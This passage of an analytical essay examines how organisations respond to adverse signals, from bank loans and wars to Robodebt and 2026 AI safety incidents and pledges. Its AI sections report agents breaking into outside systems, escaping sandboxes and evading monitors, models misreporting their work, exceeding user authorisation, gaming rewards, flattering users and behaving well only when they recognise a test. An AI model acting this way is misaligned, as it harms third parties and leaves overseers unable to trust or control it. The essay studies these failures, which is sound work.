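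Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested whether responsibility for a loan delays provisions for losses and write-offs. They followed 132 California banks for nine years and compared changes in senior management with provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs tended to rise after senior managers left, but they did not predict which managers would leave, which counts against the idea that the banks were simply firing people for bad loans.

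This is the change-of-leader test that was impossible at Emirates, and the result supports the past-investment explanation. The provisions changed too, which suggests that responsibility distorts the bank's recorded belief as well as its willingness to act. McNamara and colleagues found that lenders resisted downgrading some borrowers' risk ratings, which supports the same conclusion.

However, new managers have their own reasons to be pessimistic, because they can blame early losses on their predecessors and take credit for any recovery. If the old manager set aside 6 for losses and the new one sets aside 18, the correct figure may lie between them, in which case the gap would overstate how far the old manager's belief had lagged behind the evidence.

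The old managers may also have seen the losses coming. Chulkov (2024), in *Turnover by Non-CEO Executives in Top Management Teams and Escalation of Commitment*, describes how executives may conceal an error, escalate their commitment to it and leave before the outcome is known. Departures would then come before write-offs even if the new managers were no more candid than the old ones. In that case the old managers had updated their beliefs without recording the losses in the bank's accounts.

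Some bankers have reason to conceal bad news. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, traced the careers of nearly 1,500 bankers at major corporate banking departments from 1994 to 2014. Bankers were more likely to leave their bank after a borrower in their portfolio defaulted, went bankrupt or was downgraded. Staw and colleagues found no such effect, but they studied senior executives, who may be harder to blame for a particular loan. A banker who expects to lose her job over a default has a motive to lend the borrower a little more in the hope of preventing it, even if she has judged the borrower's prospects correctly.

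### Leaders who are responsible for a war

Political leaders can have the same motive. Suppose a war is going badly, and if the leader stops now, the country will lose 20 and he will certainly lose office. If he fights on, there is a one in ten chance that an ally will finally send the army it promised, in which case the country will gain 20 and he will stay in office. Otherwise the country will lose 50 and he will lose office anyway.

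| Decision | Average result for the country | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −20 | 0% |
| Fight on | −43 | 10% |

Fighting on leaves the country 23 worse off on average, but it is the leader's only chance. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke analysed it in 1994 as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (here the public) entrusts a decision to another (the leader) with different interests.

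A leader who cared only about the country would fight on only if he put the ally's reliability at 43% or more, while one who cares only about his career will fight on at 10%, or even 1%. The second leader's persistence is therefore almost no evidence of what he believes about the ally. Nor is he honouring a sunk cost, because losing office is something that would happen to him if he stopped. This exit cost can explain his decision, but it doesn't justify it, because it falls on him and not on the country.

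The argument depends on voters or other powerful groups punishing leaders for wars they were responsible for. Croco tested this in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011). She called a leader culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. In *Understanding Leader Behavior*, she describes a dataset of 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. She found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost, but not other leaders who lost.

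Under her definition, a change of leader can also be a poor test, because a successor from the same party may share the blame for the war and so have the same reason to continue it.

Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. This fits Croco's argument that they can't risk accepting a bad settlement, but the result could have other causes. Leaders who start wars can choose ones they expect to win, while many successors take over because the war is already going badly. Croco controls for the balance of forces, the enemy's aims and whether the state joined voluntarily. This reduces the problem, though a successor may still inherit a war that has gone worse than the balance of forces would suggest.

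In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok argues that wars are less likely to end while a leader responsible for the war is in power. Prorok also predicts that leaders who gamble by fighting on will have more crushing defeats as well as more victories, because they refuse the moderate loss they could have had by stopping.

Leaders may be able to end a war without victory by blaming a minister, as Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) argue. Using records of thousands of foreign ministers, they found that replacing the foreign minister shortened interstate wars that ended in defeat. A leader who can shift the blame has less need to gamble on victory. But he may also replace his minister because he has already decided to make peace, in which case the replacement did not cause that decision.

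Leadership also affects whether governments stay in coalition wars. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, collected data on all such operations in those years and found that countries were more likely to withdraw early after a change of leader. Leaders don't change at random, so the researchers also compared cases that were similar in other respects, and the result held.

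They suggest three reasons. A new leader may judge information about the war more accurately because he has no original decision to defend, which would mean his predecessor under-updated. He may be less trapped by supporters and allies who want the war to continue, which would mean his predecessor stayed because leaving would have hurt him personally. Or he may want different things. A leader who values an operation less should leave it sooner even if he agrees with his predecessor about how it is going, so in this case neither leader need have made a mistake.

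Spain's withdrawal from Iraq, one of the researchers' examples, fits the third reason best. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero had promised during his campaign to bring the troops home, and he withdrew all 1,300 within two months of winning the March 2004 election. He had decided before he took office or saw the government's information, so his decision is weak evidence that his predecessor had misread the war.

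Tago's earlier study of the coalition in Iraq from 2003 to 2006, which Pilster and colleagues review, found that a change of leader did not by itself make withdrawal more likely, but that countries tended to end their commitments in months when they held elections. There is no reason to expect news of the war's progress to follow each country's electoral calendar, so this pattern suggests that domestic politics often decided when governments left. It also means that a coalition partner's next election is a warning sign whose date the other members usually know in advance.

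## Deploying and scaling AI after adverse signals

Organisations can also learn too slowly about systems they build or run themselves. Companies and governments that use AI receive many adverse signals about it, and after each one they have to decide whether to carry on. To show that an organisation under-updated, a critic has to establish what it knew at the time, how far that should have changed its assessment, and what it did next. The critic also needs to know how many similar signals were false alarms. If 95 of every 100 warnings are false, it may be right to go ahead after a single warning, even though going ahead after any of the other five will look negligent afterwards.

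### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can persist with an automated system after warnings. The scheme used a simple automated calculation, not machine learning, so it is a precedent for how officials handle bad news, not for how AI behaves. It began in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began work in 2022, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

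Suppose a student earns $26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months while earning nothing. The calculation spreads her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts $1,000 for each fortnight she was claiming and shows her owing money.

Australia's Department of Human Services outlined the scheme in June 2014. That November, lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

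The Robodebt scheme ran until 2019 despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Federal Court eventually found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024).

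Welfare agencies often lose individual cases, and most of those losses are weak evidence about the agency's methods. But a ruling against the method itself applies to every debt the method produced. Suppose tribunals reject a lawful method in 2% of cases and an unlawful one in 40%. A rejection is then 20 times as likely if the method is unlawful. An official who was 90% sure that the method was lawful should drop to 31% after one rejection and to about 2% after a second.

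The commission's findings, published in July 2023, suggest that under-updating was only part of the problem. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" and wrote that officials seemed to have had little interest in whether the scheme was legal. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis. The advice of November 2014 seems to have got lost between two departments, much as warnings about Afghan units did on their way to Washington. But the people who hid the legal problem already believed it existed, so for them, at least, the failure was not under-updating.

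### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had much less warning about its update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later admitted that this "was the wrong call" (FXStreet, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting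 its measurements over its testers.

Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of a serious fault at 5%, and testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one. Their unease should have raised the estimate to about 14%. If users are half as likely to approve of a faulty update as of a sound one, their approval should then have lowered it to about 7%. But users may well approve of a model that flatters them, so their approval was no evidence against this particular fault, and the estimate should have stayed at 14%. On this account, OpenAI's error was to give users' approval too much weight.

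Whether 14% was high enough to justify holding back the update depends on how much would be lost by waiting, which is probably little for a routine update. It also depends on how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI would know better than its critics. OpenAI's reversal within three days is easier to praise. It lost little by withdrawing the update, because an earlier version was ready to replace it.

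### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 were more serious, and stopping was more expensive. In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Over the next four months, OpenAI stopped and restarted its work several times.

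| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, an unreleased model that may have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical but judges its safeguards good enough for release |
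| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause after a research model gains limited internet access |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

A model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release, it may have been the first leading developer to commit to holding back one of its own models over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

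OpenAI's response suggests that it updated its beliefs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. It began to require monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Like Emirates' refurbished aircraft, these precautions are an expensive hedge, but they don't show that OpenAI updated its beliefs enough.

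The decision to release Astra rested partly on a new test. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July incident and placed tempting but off-limits targets nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards switched off. Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Passing the test is strong evidence that Astra is safe only if it would have behaved the same way outside a test. The blogger thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already very aware of when it was being evaluated, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Suppose OpenAI initially put the chance that Astra was dangerous at 30%, and a dangerous model would pass the test only 10% of the time. A pass should then lower the chance to 4%. If a dangerous model recognises half of these tests and always behaves well in those, it will pass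 55% of the time, and a pass should lower the chance only to 19%.

The second pause showed that the first round of repairs had left gaps. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found ways out of their restricted environments and onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting, and that it said the agents had found no easy way out that would also have hidden them from its monitors. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than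 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

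The model that OpenAI released in its place, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a related weakness. According to its safety report, which thezvi quotes, it was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and better at evading monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 may still have been far more honest than GPT-6.1, in which case OpenAI applied the same standard to both, but if it was only slightly more honest, OpenAI lowered its standard within two months.

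### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, acted on some warnings before the summer. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It also flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

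The same account gives a clear example of people discounting adverse signals. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have had good reason to be sceptical. If only one flag in ten is genuine, someone who dismisses them all will be right nine times out of ten but still let every fault through. Every flag is therefore worth checking when the effort is small compared with the harm a missed fault would do.

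On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, during evaluations going back to April. It had started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own, and in August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such evaluations, and only after the evaluations had ended. Its managers could hardly under-update on incidents they didn't know about, but they had decided how thoroughly to check for them.

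The later search gives an unusually good idea of how many similar signals came to nothing. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Such incidents are therefore extremely rare across all records, but most of those records come from ordinary work that gave a model little chance to do harm. Among the roughly 141,000 cybersecurity records in the original search, six runs attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. That rate is still high, because a reliable model should almost never commit a break-in.

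Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly stated that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

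Anthropic paused only some of its work. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed its pauses about two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments.

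### Slow learning, timely caution or competition

The speed of these responses favours the view that both companies updated in time. OpenAI paused training within weeks of a clear breach, whereas Robodebt ran for about four years. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 on the eve of its developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A company that cared only about beating its rival would have been reluctant to do that. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing was due that week.

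The months before July provide better evidence of slow learning. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same misbehaviour in reports on earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, as saying that researchers at the AI companies had found the problem "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". Both companies then kept finding more incidents and weaknesses. These revisions all went in one direction, like Tim Clark's delivery dates, but they are weaker evidence of under-updating than his dates because the companies were also searching harder each time and their models were becoming more capable.

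Competition could explain why a company would press ahead even after taking adverse signals into account. Suppose a month's delay would lose a developer 3 units of business and halve the chance of a serious accident. In an accident, the developer would lose 20 units and everyone else would lose 80. The developer gains from waiting only if it puts the chance of an accident above 30%, but waiting is worthwhile above 6% if everyone's losses are counted. A developer that puts the chance at 20% and goes ahead may therefore have updated correctly on the evidence. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, waiting achieves less.

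Both companies have made statements that fit this explanation. OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible. Companies that thought the danger was small would have little reason to ask for this, unless they expected a slowdown to hurt their competitors more. The two companies were also competing for investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

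Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The pauses therefore cannot have slowed the company much overall. During those 11 weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, though a company can consistently want everyone to slow down together and refuse to do so alone.

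METR also found an adverse signal that Anthropic may have underweighted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

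Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration either. They had no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason people underestimated it.

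The three explanations probably apply to different decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have responded promptly to unmistakable break-ins. They were slower to look for, or act on, the milder signals that came before. Competition matters most to the decisions to restart and release, where the companies did less than their stated worries would suggest. Dated internal forecasts would help to show which explanation applies. If OpenAI's staff thought on 28 August that another escape within a month was unlikely, the incident in September counts against their judgment. If they thought it likely and restarted anyway, something other than their estimate of the risk drove the decision.

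### Giving up too soon

People can also lose confidence in an automated system too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

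Suppose a good model makes errors in 10% of its forecasts, a bad one in 30% and a human in 20%. Someone who is 90% sure that her model is the good one should still be 75% sure after it makes one error. Its expected error rate is then 15%, which is below the human's, so she should keep using it. A single break-in deserves a much stronger reaction, as does a missed payment between banks.

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoid it, but this aversion has limits. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people generally gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice, which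 made them less accurate. People may therefore trust a system too much until they first see it fail, and too little afterwards.

Companies abandon many AI projects. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had dropped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The same year, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk controls.

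These figures don't show that companies over-reacted. A pilot project is a cheap way to find out whether an idea works, so a company that runs ten and cancels six may be learning as it should. To identify over-reaction, a researcher would need to know how the cancelled projects would have turned out, and hardly anyone collects that information. An organisation that continues with a bad system may eventually face a court case or a royal commission, whereas one that abandons a good system usually never learns that it was good. The public record therefore probably overstates how common under-updating is relative to over-reaction.

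## How AI companies and governments respond when safety promises are broken

AI companies also make safety promises to governments and to one another. A government that accepts such a promise in place of a law depends on the company to keep it. A developer that slows down to make its models safer depends on its rivals to slow down too, because otherwise the main result is that it falls behind.

### How many promises companies have kept

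In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

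OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so these scores don't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Suppose an official is 80% sure that a company has kept a promise, and companies that keep one publish proof of it 60% of the time. If companies that break the promise never have proof to publish, they are 2.5 times as likely to be silent as companies that keep it, and the company's silence should lower her confidence to 62%. If only 20% of companies that keep the promise publish proof, her confidence should fall only to 76%.

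The second figure is probably closer for the commitment with the lowest score, which was to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, but publishing details of their security could help thieves. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right if, as the paper also reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.

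Some scores were too generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatory companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and labelling, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

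In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish safety frameworks explaining how they would keep risks below them. If they couldn't, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". By late 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These failures are clearer breaches than most of the zero scores for the 2023 commitments, because the companies had promised to publish a document.

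AI companies promise little in their existing safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%. The researchers also found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept them. A government that relies on such vague commitments may never see a clear breach, however the company behaves.

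### "We hold back if others do"

A developer can make its promise depend on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers each have a powerful model whose safeguards aren't ready. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, counting both business and safety. The other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −6 |
| Go ahead | 7 | 0 |

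If the rival holds back with probability p, the developer's average payoff is 16p − 6 from holding back and 7p from going ahead. The developer should therefore hold back if p is at least 0.67, the same threshold as in the earlier example with free exit.

A developer that puts p at 0.80 expects 6.8 from holding back and 5.6 from going ahead, so it holds back. If one clear breach lowers p to 0.60, as in the earlier example, the developer expects 3.6 from holding back and 4.2 from going ahead, so it should go ahead. If it gives the breach only half its proper weight, it puts p at 0.71 and keeps holding back.

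A developer that distrusts its rival can make the rival less trustworthy, whereas Emirates' opinion of Boeing does little to make an aircraft late. If the developer goes ahead, the rival sees a breach and becomes more likely to go ahead too. Two developers that both start with trust at 0.80 will hold back and get 10 each, but if both start at 0.60, they will go ahead and get nothing, and each will think the other's conduct proved it right. Being somewhat slow to react can therefore benefit both, as leniency did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, especially if the apparent breach was a misunderstanding.

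A conditional pledge is worthless if the developer would rather get ahead alone. If going ahead while the rival held back were worth 12 instead of 7, the developer would do better to go ahead at every value of p.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, used to require the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

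Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that matches the −6 in the table. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. This is hardly under-updating, because Anthropic was acting on a forecast about its rivals and not on a breach by one of them.

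Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the security it might need was beyond any single company. It had also hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable, but they had moved slowly. No government had promised this, so the error was in Anthropic's prior expectation.

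Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then delay if necessary to match their safety.

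The promise to match competitors is hard to trigger because all of them must qualify. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to qualify, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, and will then have to use its judgment.

Competition could have led Anthropic to drop the pledge even if it trusted its rivals. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. That could mean it expected rivals to be careless, or that pausing had become too expensive whatever they did. If distrust was the reason, Anthropic should be willing to delay once it has good evidence that rivals are careful, so its behaviour then would help to show which explanation is right.

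Anthropic changed its pledge before the pledge required a pause, so it didn't breach it, but the change also gave other companies and governments reason to rely less on its commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that dropping a commitment openly shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. That is a good reason to think Anthropic is honest, but not to rely on its next pledge for long. By 8 July Anthropic was on version 3.4 of the policy, though some of the changes may have been minor.

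Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if its risks exceed their thresholds. That promise makes no exception for when rivals are careless, but Anthropic says it is often unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### A promise that is easier to match

In September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

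A developer risks much less by admitting evaluators than by pausing. If its rival doesn't follow, the developer has exposed some secrets and used some staff time, but it hasn't fallen far behind. Suppose its loss is 1 instead of 6, while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold then falls from 0.67 to 0.25, so two companies that distrust each other too much to pause together could still both admit evaluators.

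Evaluators could also make later promises to pause more credible. An apparent breach is weaker evidence when nobody is sure it happened, and an evaluator inside the company can remove much of that doubt. But rivals benefit only if the evaluator can tell them what it found, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest that evaluators may not be free to do so.

### Did governments ask for stronger terms?

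States tend to demand more precise treaties from allies that have broken promises. The terms governments have sought from AI companies don't follow such a clear pattern.

| Agreement or request | What it asks of companies | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, share information, protect model weights | Outside testers, but nobody to monitor compliance |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Set risk thresholds, publish frameworks, hold back models that are too dangerous | Anyone can read the published frameworks |
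| US executive order, June 2026 | Give the government early access to advanced models | Government review before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee | An external auditor or evaluator |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments because it calls for someone outside the company to check that its safeguards work. But unlike the Seoul commitments, it includes no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

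The June 2026 executive order became weaker before President Trump signed it. In the signed version, the government asks for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An adviser cited by PPC Land said Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after industry pushback. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported, but companies would also say that about an order that imposed little on them.

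Broken pledges probably did not prompt any of these changes. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the June order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of new models. The accord came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A different administration had also obtained the 2023 commitments, so the new terms may reflect different preferences rather than a lower opinion of the companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

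A better comparison is between the voluntary commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023 and those it obtained in 2024 on image-based sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public checking. They find that the 2024 commitments meet some of these recommendations, unlike the 2023 ones. Officials may have learned from the earlier commitments, but they can't have been reacting to the scores, which came out in 2025.

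### Voluntary pledges and binding audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House safety accord on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. By contrast, Illinois' SB 315 is a binding audit law.

Voluntary pledges have advantages. Companies can try different approaches, countries with different legal systems can use the same terms, and one company's pledge can prompt others to make similar ones. Anthropic says its original policy led its staff to build better safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and the other companies might have acted anyway. California, New York and the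 European Union have since begun to require developers to publish policies of this kind.

The 2023 scores don't establish that pledges change behaviour either, because nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without the pledge. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the pledge's terms.

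The main argument against voluntary pledges is that breaking them carries no penalty. In the payoff table, a penalty of 3 for going ahead would lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33, so a developer would keep holding back even after one clear breach by its rival. The rival would face the same penalty, which is a reason to expect it to hold back too. A legal duty also remains in force when a company rewrites its policy.

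An audit law doesn't necessarily impose that penalty, since it can require companies to be audited without requiring them to hold back. It is more certain to provide better evidence, but how much better depends on the auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A binding law that left these points open would have the same weakness.

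### What had happened by December 2026

The government acted first. In October Trump announced a task force on AI, which had adopted a charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force took its first action in response to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027.

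On 3 December members of the task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

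More than two months after signing, the companies had agreed on a timetable, and none of its deadlines had passed. The dates still improve the accord, because an outsider can now tell if a company fails to hire an auditor on time. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is free to report bad news.

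## What makes organisations act on bad news sooner

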